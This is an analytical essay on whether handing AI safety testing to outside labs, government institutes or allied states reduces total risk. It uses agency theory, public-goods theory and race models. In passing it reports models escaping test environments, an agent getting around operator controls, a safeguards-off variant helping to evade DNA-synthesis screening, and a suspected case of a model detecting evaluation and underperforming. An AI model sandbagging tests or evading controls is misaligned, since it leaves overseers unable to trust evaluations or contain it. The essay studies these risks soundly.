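# Does Delegating AI Safety Work to Other Labs or Allied States Reduce Total Risk?

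## Background: which safety tasks are handed over, and to whom

Delegation in AI safety means giving another organisation or state a safety task that one would otherwise do oneself, or relying on it to do that task. In autumn 2026, for example, the American company OpenAI gave its unreleased model GPT-6.2 Astra to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, which tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. The question is whether such delegation lowers the total risk from AI or only moves it somewhere else.

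OpenAI released the model on 17 November, together with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a system card being the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. It contains UK AISI's results as well as the company's own. Two weeks later the institute published a further test, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Such safeguards-off testing measures the most a model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary user could get out of it. In the vocabulary of economics OpenAI is here the principal, the party that delegates, and UK AISI is the agent, the party that carries out the task. (An "AI agent", a model that works through many steps by itself, is a different thing.)

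### Three acts under one word

OpenAI kept its own cyber tests and let UK AISI run additional ones. This only just fits the definition of delegation, since OpenAI gave nothing up. The developer can fix any problem the outside tester finds, and it has still done its own work if the tester finds none. But an added check can also do harm. The model runs in one more place, from which it could leak or escape, and a clean result may tempt the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

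Replacing one's own work with a partner's is a bigger step, because then there is only one check. It makes people safer only if the partner does the job better than the principal would have. Microsoft comes close to doing this for national security and large-scale public safety risks. In IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, says that Microsoft does many kinds of testing itself, but that tests for these risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by government institutes and the agencies they work with. If she is right, Microsoft couldn't run a full version of those tests in-house.

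A party may also assume that someone else will do the work when nobody has agreed to do it. No contract assigns the tasks, so nobody is in breach when one goes undone. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* what role government testing plays if the largest companies also build their own evaluation teams and hire outside firms. He doesn't claim that a danger has already gone unchecked by all three. But a developer could rely on the government to look for a danger while the government relies on the developer's contractors, and both could be wrong. Such an assumption adds no check that could offset this danger.

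### Total risk, own risk and blame

Total risk is the chance of serious harm from all parties' actions together, including harm caused by the delegated work itself. It can rise even as the delegator's own risk falls. In a hypothetical case, a lab's new model has a 3 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster after release, and an outside test lowers that to 2 in 1,000. The tester's copy of the model adds 0.5 in 1,000, because someone could steal it or it could escape the test environment (developers disclosed such escapes in 2026). A rival reads the published findings and decides to skip a check on its own similar model, which adds another 1 in 1,000. Total risk rises from 3 to about 3.5 in 1,000.

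Legal liability, which concerns who must answer or pay after harm has happened, is also a separate matter. A contract can shift liability from a lab to a tester without changing the chance of harm. A lab may also stay fully liable for a model that its partners have made much safer.

### The bodies that take on the work

UK AISI is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the British science department, set up in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion piece friendly to the institute, credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The piece also points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its access depends on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews.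 Access resumed after 17 days.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

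CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and some testing may happen in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

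Accounts differ on what was agreed with Britain that month. IT Pro reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had all agreed to hand models to both institutes. AISI's announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, named only Microsoft. It described joint work on methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Google DeepMind has a separate research memorandum with AISI. AISI's announcement is the better source, and based on it, the British agreement looks more like a research partnership than a promise to submit every new model.

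CAISI, which signed the American agreements in May, ended the year without a permanent head. Its director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House. Two former officials then told Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre may therefore be less independent than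 when it signed the agreements.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links many of them. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members use the network to compare test methods and try them out together. Each government pays for its own institute, and membership does not entitle an institute to access a company's model. The institutes are also at very different stages of development. Australia's was still being established when its government summarised its memorandum with Britain on joint research and shared testing practice.

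Private organizations also test models. METR is an American research nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves. Donations fund it, and it says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it does accept free access to models and free computing credits. Irregular, a security company backed by venture capital, tests models' hacking ability for the labs that build them. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Developers decide what all of these testers see, and the Associated Press notes that the big companies can limit an outside firm's access or stop using the firm altogether.

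### The tasks

Delegation has gone furthest in capability tests, which measure what a model could do if misused or acting on its own. A developer can turn to its own national agency, as with CAISI's evaluations, or to a contractor such as Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the September 2026 model, tested against real software and hardware, succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

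UK AISI's December test is an example of an allied government doing safety work for a foreign developer. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and chose not to plant a route into it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, so the test didn't measure how the model would fare against a company that was fighting back. The institute nonetheless called its findings a floor, because it suspected that the models could do more than its testing had brought out.

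Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections hold. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a clear case of such testing by an outsider leading to a change in a product. From 26 October, OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model. One had its classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own trained refusals. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers for biological danger. SecureBio asked this variant for help in getting past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Earlier models had refused every such request with classifiers off, but the new one refused only 2.1% of them. SecureBio reported this within days, and OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused them all. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The flaw was therefore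 in a second line of defence, which matters when someone tricks the classifiers or when OpenAI turns them off for trusted customers. Governments also work on safeguards, and Microsoft's two agreements cover them on both sides of the Atlantic.

Alignment research examines whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, including when it believes nobody is watching. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI brought in UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on each evaluator's alignment tests and another on UK AISI's tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Rivals have also done this work for each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models and published the results.

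In security, which means protecting models and the systems they could attack, partners mostly share knowledge rather than take over each other's work. Microsoft works with its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to develop compatible AI security standards and to exchange sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is much less than one country relying on the other to do its testing.

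Incident response has been handed over least. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and gets around its operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include ways to cut an agent off quickly, channels for outsiders to report problems, and independent external auditors. The agencies provide advice, but whoever runs the agent is still responsible for stopping it.

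### The two positions

Critics of delegation doubt both the partner's motives and its ability to do the work. A rival lab competes for the same customers, a contractor wants to be hired again, and governments have interests of their own. Some critics of CAISI's new closeness to the White House fear that officials will soften its findings out of deference to the technology industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire UK AISI, want it to help British testing firms win business, which is a different aim from catching dangerous models. As for ability, CAISI has $10 million and no permanent head. Testing methods are also immature, and Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Even a willing and well-funded tester may be fooled. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger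 thezvi suspects that the model detected it was being evaluated in some of the biological tests and did worse than it could have, though he offers this as his best reading of mixed results.

Supporters of delegation point out that few people can do this work and that no single developer employs all of them. Virologists who can judge whether an answer would help an attacker, for example, are scarce. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret, so a company can't get it by hiring. The agencies that track weapons programmes and hostile hackers can compare a model's output with what they know, in a classified setting, without revealing that knowledge to the developer. Supporters also value independence, because an outside tester has no launch date to meet and didn't design the safeguards it is attacking. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on how to draw out the model's full abilities but kept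 control of its own methods. It found the missing refusals four days after it got access, while there was still time to change the model.

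## Theory of delegation: incentives, duplicated checks and added exposure

Critics of delegation doubt a partner's motives and its ability. Economists have studied the doubt about motives for decades in principal-agent theory. In the basic situation described in Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), an agent chooses among several actions that also affect a principal, who decides beforehand how the agent's fee will depend on the result. This only becomes a problem when luck affects the result and one side knows more than the other. For example, a lab can't work out from the result how careful a tester was, because a careless tester can be lucky and a careful one can miss something.

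Arrow divides the problem into hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does. With hidden information, the principal can see what the agent does but lacks the information the agent acted on, and so can't judge whether it was the right thing to do.

### Hidden effort

The usual hidden action is effort. Arrow's example is a patient who can't check whether her doctor is diligent, because she lacks the knowledge she went to the doctor for. A lab that brings in virologists to test a model is in much the same position. It can count their hours and read their report, but if the report lists no flaws, the lab can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the testers stopped looking too soon.

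Moral hazard, a term from fire insurance, means taking less care because someone else bears part of the harm. Insurance makes owners less careful and, according to Arrow, gives some of them a reason to commit arson. When a lab delegates testing, the tester may take less care because the lab would bear most of the losses from a failure, and the lab may take less care because an outsider now shares the blame. Arrow also applies his framework to pollution control, where society is the principal and the polluter, whose actions nobody can fully monitor, is the agent. On this view, a lab is an agent of everyone its model could hurt, even though none of them signed a contract with it.

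*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture (2016), gives the standard model. The agent chooses an effort e, at a private cost c(e), and the result x depends on effort and luck. The principal pays a fee s(x) and keeps the rest, x − s(x). The agent ends up with u(s(x)) − c(e), where u measures how much it values the money. The principal chooses the fee that leaves her best off, provided that the agent does better with the intended effort than with any other, and at least as well as it could elsewhere. If she could see the effort, she would pay a fixed sum for it. Because she can't, the fee has to vary with the result, and the agent carries a risk it dislikes.

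The best contract varies the fee most where the result is strong evidence about effort. Holmström measures that evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is after high effort than after low effort. Suppose an AI model has a 0.6% chance of causing a disaster after release if its outside tester was diligent, and a 2% chance if the tester was idle. The chance of a release without disaster is then 99.4% with the diligent tester and 98% with the idle one, a ratio of about 1.01, so an uneventful release is almost no evidence that the tester worked hard. A disaster would be better evidence about effort, but it comes too late, and a small testing firm couldn't pay for the damage. Arrow makes the same point about company presidents, who can't personally cover a large corporation's losses.

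Repeated dealings help, at least in principle. Arrow reports a result by the economist Roy Radner in which the principal keeps a running total of results and imposes a severe penalty if the total ever falls below a set threshold. With the right threshold, an honest agent is rarely penalized and a persistent shirker is certain to be penalized eventually, though this can take a long time when failures are rare. With the figures above, 50 releases would pass without disaster 74% of the time under the diligent tester and 36% of the time under the idle one, so a lab with 50 clean releases would still not know which kind of tester it had.

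It makes more sense to watch the work itself. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the result already shows. In his example of burglary insurance, a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it does, so the householder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, whatever the size of the damage. For a lab, the principle favours logs of what a tester tried, or flaws that the lab plants to see whether the tester finds them. A long report is weak evidence of effort if an idle tester could also have written it.

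A lab could also give the same model to two testers. Because both face the same difficulties, the lab can judge each one's effort better by comparing their results than by looking at either result alone. Holmström warns that such comparisons can damage cooperation between people who work together, or lead them to collude. He is also wary of strong financial incentives in general, and cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. A lab that paid its testers per flaw would probably receive many reports of minor flaws.

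Arrow thought the theory fitted practice poorly in places. Under the theory, fees should be elaborate, yet a doctor's fee doesn't depend on whether the patient recovers, even though medicine is close to a perfect case of the problem. He thought one basic reason was that a contract with many conditions takes a lot of work to write, understand and enforce. People also judge each other's work by criteria that nobody could have stated in advance, and they respond to rewards other than money. Professionals, for example, absorb a code of ethics during their training and have a reputation to protect. These motives lend some support to delegation. The staff of a nonprofit such as METR may test carefully because they want to know the answer and because their standing depends on getting it right.

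### Hidden information

Arrow's main example of hidden information is a planned economy, in which factories know how much they could produce but have reason to report less, because lower targets are easier to meet. Holmström encountered a similar problem at 23, when the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom hired him to implement a new planning model meant to help top management choose investments. The factories wanted to know which numbers to enter so that their own projects would get the money. After some months, he concluded that the whole effort was misguided.

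An AI tester knows better than its client how much its methods can detect, and it has a commercial reason to exaggerate. A government institute may rate a model as dangerous based on classified knowledge it can't share, so the lab can't check the rating. A state that relies on an ally likewise may not know how many people the ally assigned to a test, or whether the ally withheld a software vulnerability that its own intelligence service wanted to use.

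In the standard model of delegation, the agent has the private information, but in AI model testing the developer has most of it. The developer knows how it trained the model, which version it handed over and what its own staff found. By choosing what a tester sees, it partly determines what the tester will find. The developer's private information can also distort its choice of tester. Arrow describes how an insurer that charges everyone the same premium sells more insurance to high-risk customers, a problem known as adverse selection. Similarly, if the public can't tell rigorous testers from lax ones, the labs with the most to hide have the most reason to hire lax testers.

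### Differing goals

An agent may also work hard at the wrong thing. Political scientists have studied this in international bodies such as the United Nations (UN), to which states hand over tasks they could have kept. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, calls independent action that the principal doesn't want "agency slack". Slack can be shirking, in which the agent makes too little effort, or slippage, in which it moves policy towards its own preferences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like UK AISI to help British testing firms win business. If UK AISI chose its projects for that purpose, OpenAI could see that as slippage even if every test was thorough.

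Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway a principal intends to give an agent, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once all the controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for specific results. An AI tester can be in the same position if it is free to choose its methods but would lose its access after an unwelcome finding.

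They define a principal more strictly than usual, as a party that can both grant authority and take it back. OpenAI fits this definition with a contractor like Irregular, but not with UK AISI, whose authority comes from the British government. OpenAI can only withhold the model from UK AISI. A state that relies on an ally's agency has even less control, because it can't hire the agency's staff, give them instructions or cut their budget. It can only stop relying on the agency, and by then it may have no testers of its own.

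Those missing powers matter in practice. *Regaining control of errant agents* (2017) compared the European Commission during the 2015 eurozone crisis with the World Health Organization in the 1990s and found that states regain control more easily when they monitor the body centrally and can credibly threaten sanctions such as budget cuts. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (2022) studied sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations of conditions that led to slack. In both, the staffing rules favoured the institution over its member states. In one, the institution also had wide access to third parties, and in the other it also had broad authority and a vague mandate. Sixteen cases can't show how often slack occurs, and UN bodies are much larger and older than the AI institutes. Still, an ally has no say over an institute's staffing, budget or mandate, so it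 would have to rely on the host government to correct any slack.

### Free-riding on shared safety work

When several labs or states would benefit from the same safety work and nobody has been assigned it, each may wait for another to do it. Economists call such work a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit from it and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that how much parties free-ride depends on how their contributions combine. The amount of the good provided may be the sum of the contributions, the smallest of them (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with city walls. A city's defence may depend on the builders' combined work, on the lowest stretch of a wall if attackers climb over there, or on the highest wall if the city has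 several.

A published alignment method resembles a best-shot good. Once one lab has published a reliable way to detect deception in models, every lab can use it, and the second-best method adds little. AI Impacts (2016), applying a classification by the economist Scott Barrett, puts the technical side of alignment in the same class as defence against asteroids, which at least one country would probably find worth funding alone. Someone may well do the work, but do less of it than all the beneficiaries together would want, because whoever funds it counts only their own benefit. The classification is therefore compatible with Hirshleifer's finding that the best-shot rule makes undersupply worse.

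In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the best-shot work, even if another party could do it more cheaply. This is a good argument for deliberate delegation, because the other parties could pay the cheapest capable lab to do the research. Several attempts still make sense when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

Containment of dangerous models is closer to a weakest-link good, since a thief needs only one copy and will take it from whoever guards it worst. Barrett's examples of such goods include securing nuclear materials. Free-riding is less tempting here because anyone who slackens lowers everyone's security to their own level. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot, and its experiments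 strongly confirmed this.

Containment is still hard to share. In Varian's weakest-link case, reliability depends on the party with the least to gain relative to its costs. Adding identical parties does no harm, but if costs differ, each new party may be the weakest, so reliability tends to fall as the group grows. A partner may have poor security because it finds security expensive, not because it is free-riding. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it, and Barrett likewise recommends universal minimum standards for weakest-link goods.

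Broad testing depends mostly on the testers' summed effort, because different testers search different areas and their findings add up. Varian again finds that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio does the work while the others free-ride. If the parties act in turn, the first can do very little and leave the rest to someone who cares more, and total reliability is then the same as, or lower than, if both had chosen at once. A lab would be doing this if it ran a thin in-house check before sending its model to a government institute.

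Some safety work can't be delegated under any of these rules. AI Impacts classes a country's decision not to seize the benefits of superintelligence for itself as "mutual restraint". This depends on every country holding back, so no country can do it on another's behalf.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how far this framework suits AI. The paper comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and several other organisations, some of them Chinese. Their main worry is that calling safety a global public good could dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states, which people now look to to make AI safe. A leading lab could point to others that haven't done their share. They also suggest that companies may invest less in safety research if they have to share the results while paying the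 costs themselves. They argue from incentives and don't measure either effect. They propose building up from local and national rules, with clear responsibilities at each level.

Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety work improves AI systems generally. They think that incident-response plans, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from such improvements, but that technical alignment research often can't. This complicates the best-shot case, because a lab that publishes an alignment method may also help its rivals build more powerful models.

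### Duplicated checks: an illustration

In this invented example, a model has a dangerous flaw with probability 10%, and the lab's own check misses such a flaw 20% of the time. The example assumes that the lab fixes every flaw anyone finds and that every missed flaw leads to disaster. The risk without outside help is therefore 10% × 20%, or 2.0%. An outside tester can change this risk in several ways. The last column adds a 1% chance that the outside test itself causes a disaster, for example because someone steals the tester's copy of the model.

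| Arrangement | Risk from missed flaws | Total with a 1% test hazard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lab alone, missing 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% (no outside test) |
| Lab plus an independent tester missing 30% | 0.6% | about 1.6% |
| The same, but the lab relaxes and misses 40% | 1.2% | about 2.2% |
| The tester replaces the lab | 3.0% | about 4.0% |
| The tester misses every flaw the lab misses | 2.0% | about 3.0% |

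Even the relaxed lab is safer with a tester than without one, unless the hazard is present, in which case it would have been safer keeping the model in-house.

A lab might relax even if it cared about nothing but safety. When it works alone, cutting its miss rate by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.1 points. Once an independent tester catches 70% of what gets through, the same improvement lowers the risk by only 0.03 points, so a sensible lab may spend the money elsewhere. Moral hazard then adds to this if the lab also expects to share the blame. (Releasing a bolder model because the checks are better is a different reaction, called risk compensation.)

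The last row of the table describes a correlated miss, in which two checks overlook the same danger because they share methods, assumptions or information. In software engineering, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, which would make a majority vote among them very reliable. According to the engineer Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and over a million tests per version, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the one problem they studied.

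A tester's value to the lab therefore depends on how many of the lab's missed flaws it also misses, rather than on its overall miss rate. A tester that misses 30% of all flaws but 60% of those the lab missed would leave a risk of 1.2%, before counting any hazard. One that misses half of all flaws but only 20% of those the lab missed would leave 0.4%. The second tester is worse overall but much more useful to this lab. This favours partners with different training, methods and sources, such as an intelligence agency, over a contractor staffed by the lab's former employees.

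Nuclear security has had a similar argument about guards. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged American nuclear plants to hire more of them. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could make the plants less secure, because guards may share a common failure, leave the work to each other or encourage managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of these mechanisms. Common failures made the system backfire, and shirking made this worse. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments only prove the need to think carefully about numbers, and that more guards might still help substantially. The table supports Bunn, since the same outside tester can be a clear gain or a loss depending on the other figures.

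### Exposure and the number of sites

Suppose n sites hold a model, and each independently has a probability p of letting it leak or escape. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, this is 4.9% for five sites and 9.6% for ten. If one of the five sites is careless and has a 5% chance of failure, the total rises to 8.7%. Containment is therefore slightly worse than a pure weakest-link good, because even an equally careful new partner adds some risk.

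Shared methods make flaws harder to find, but for a given failure rate per site, correlated failures lower the chance that a copy leaks. If all five sites used the same software and always failed together, that chance would be back at 1%.

Each extra tester also reduces the risk from missed flaws by less than the one before, while each new copy adds about as much exposure as the last. In the illustration, one independent outside tester lowers total risk from 2.0% to about 1.6%. A second, equally good and equally exposed, cuts the risk from missed flaws to 0.18% but raises the total to about 2.2%. If the hazard per site were 0.1% instead of 1%, total risk would fall through the third tester and rise with the fourth. A lab can avoid part of this trade-off by letting testers work on its own systems, which adds a check without adding a copy.

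### What decides whether delegation helps

The illustration can be written as a formula. Let q be the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, m the lab's miss rate when it works alone, and m′ its miss rate once an outsider is involved. Let k be the share of the lab's missed flaws that the outsider also misses, and h the risk created by the outside test. To a close approximation, delegation lowers total risk when q × (m − m′k) is greater than h. Rivals' reactions to the published results would need another term.

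With the figures above, if the lab stays as careful as before, the outsider has to catch about half of the flaws the lab misses to offset a 1% hazard. If the outsider catches 70% of them, the lab's own miss rate can rise from 20% to about 33% before delegation stops reducing total risk. If the lab's miss rate stays at 20% and the hazard at 1%, the same outsider reduces total risk only when the model has more than about a 7% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Outside testing that is well worth doing for a frontier model could therefore add risk if a lab extended it to every minor update.

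The algebra doesn't show how large these quantities are, so it can't settle the critics' doubt about ability, which concerns k, or their doubt about motives, which partly concerns m′. The share of common misses is especially hard to measure because it concerns flaws that both sides failed to find. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independent failure in software that has to be extremely reliable, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to take it as given. A lab could estimate k roughly by giving its tester an old model with flaws that its own staff had missed and only found later. But flaws that someone eventually found may be easier to find than the rest, so the estimate would probably overstate the tester's ability.

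## Race models: when shared safety knowledge raises risk

When one lab publishes a safety method, total risk may rise if the method persuades a rival that a risky model is now safe enough to release. Economists and political scientists study such reactions with race models, in which several competitors develop a dangerous technology and safety work slows them down. The first to finish wins a prize, but a disaster harms them all. Each competitor therefore gets the full benefit of going faster but bears only part of the risk it creates.

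For AI, these models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the 2016 model, a firm's capability is how fast it could develop transformative AI without precautions, and precautions slow it down. The fastest firm wins, and a disaster may follow if it took too few precautions. A firm that cuts safety improves its own chance of winning and gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that this "race to the bottom" could continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

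How hard the firms race depends on their enmity, e, which measures how much worse a rival's win is for a firm than its own. If S is the chance that the race ends without a disaster, each of n evenly matched firms has an expected payoff of S × [1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n]. With two firms and a 90% chance of a safe finish, the expected payoff is 0.9 when e is 0, because a firm does just as well if its rival wins and so has no reason to cut corners. It falls to 0.45 when e is 1, because losing to a rival is then as bad as a disaster.

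In this model, firms choose their precautions only once. Studying what happens when safety knowledge improves requires a model in which competitors can also wait until they know more.

### Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents such a model. Two states compete for a military or political advantage that goes to the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see, and after every period a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up.

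In each period, both states decide at the same time whether to wait or use the technology, and which version to use. A state at level 2 can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster, which gives both sides a reason to wait.

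A disaster costs both states 1. If there is none, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses e, which lies between 0 and 1. Losing is therefore always bad but never as bad as a disaster. (A government that would rather risk annihilation than let its rival win falls outside the model.)

Stafford and colleagues then varied the danger of the most powerful version each state could build. This danger is the same for both states at a given level of knowledge, so reducing it works like shared safety knowledge. The reduction directly makes each use of that version less likely to end in disaster, but a state may respond by using a version it had been avoiding (risk compensation). One state's bolder choice also pressures the other to follow.

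One of their worked cases shows the size of the second effect, with enmity at 0.3, one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. When the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard draws level. Below about 17%, they use their most powerful versions at every stage. A discovery that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore end all restraint and raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Once the danger is below the 17% threshold, the states have no restraint left to give up, so any further improvement in safety lowers the total risk.

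The threshold is lower when enmity is higher. Bitter rivals use their most powerful versions even when these are very dangerous, so a safety improvement does little to make them less cautious. Friendlier rivals hold back for longer, and a modest improvement may be enough to persuade them to use those versions. Partial safety knowledge is therefore more likely to backfire between friendly rivals than between bitter ones, even though people would normally share it with their friends first.

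That doesn't mean that allies should stop helping each other. In the model, more enmity never makes the race safer, so the friendly pair usually starts from a lower risk. Also, only enmity between competitors matters. Stafford and colleagues think it unlikely that Britain would trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, so the two countries are hardly racing each other. When UK AISI helps OpenAI make a model safer, the effect on risk depends on OpenAI's rivalry with Google DeepMind or Anthropic, or America's with China, not on how friendly Britain is with the United States.

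Sharing can also help a laggard catch up. If enmity is high and the laggard's older technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard takes the risk of racing with it. Helping it catch up then lowers total risk, because it can be more careful. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance, it stays out of the race until it catches up, so helping it raises total risk. Stafford and colleagues warn middle powers against basing their strategy on this, and think reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap.

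They advise safety researchers to consider waiting to share their work until it makes a substantial difference, or to work on the less powerful version so that states prefer it. But while researchers wait, a state that already uses the powerful version goes on using it without the improvement.

The full text of *Safety Not Guaranteed* dates from November 2022 and is labelled "Preliminary". A finished version has probably not appeared, since Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, still cite the 2022 working paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, does list the paper under a new subtitle, but with almost the same abstract. Stafford and colleagues found that the main results also hold with more than two states and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But they mostly report the safest equilibrium, and states that fail to coordinate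 on it could do worse.

### An illustration

In this invented example, a player gains 100 by winning and loses 500 in a disaster. A cautious version of its technology wins 50% of the time and has a 2% disaster risk, so it is worth 50 − 10 = 40. A powerful version wins 80% of the time but has a 20% disaster risk, so it is worth 80 − 100 = −20. The player chooses the cautious version. The last two rows of the table add enmity, which means the player loses 200 if the rival wins and there is no disaster.

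| Situation | Value of cautious version | Value of powerful version | Resulting disaster risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before sharing | 40 | −20 | 2% |
| Shared knowledge cuts the powerful version's risk to 6% | 40 | 50 | 6% |
| A further advance cuts it to 1% | 40 | 75 | 1% |
| High enmity, before sharing | −56 | −20 | 20% |
| High enmity, risk cut to 6% | −56 | 22 | 6% |

The player switches to the powerful version as soon as its risk falls below 8%. Any advance that leaves that risk between 2% and 8% therefore makes the world more dangerous than before, and only an advance that brings it below 2% makes the world safer. With high enmity, the player was already using the powerful version, so the same knowledge cuts the risk from 20% to 6%.

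A test result can affect a player's choice differently from a safety improvement. If a player without much enmity believed that the powerful version's risk was 6% and an outside tester showed that it was really 20%, the player would go back to the cautious version. A false all-clear is the worst case, because the player then chooses the powerful version believing that the risk is 6% when it is really 20%.

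### How safety research can speed up development

A developer can react in the same way even without a rival. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley" problem. A developer won't release a model so badly aligned that it would probably cause a catastrophe that ruins the developer too. A very well aligned model is safe to release unless the developer misuses it. Between these extremes, releasing the model is worth the risk for the developer but not for society.

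To see how this happens with the figures above, suppose a disaster would also cause outsiders a loss of 1,500. Counting everyone, the cautious version is worth 40 − 30 = 10, and the powerful one with a 6% risk is worth 50 − 90 = −40. The player still switches to the powerful version because that raises its own payoff from 40 to 50.

Guest and colleagues also describe more direct ways that safety research can lead to dangerous development. Alignment makes a model do what its developer wants, which makes the model more useful, including for building the next one. A researcher trying to control models may find a way to improve them. A lab may also use money or staff meant for alignment to make its models more capable.

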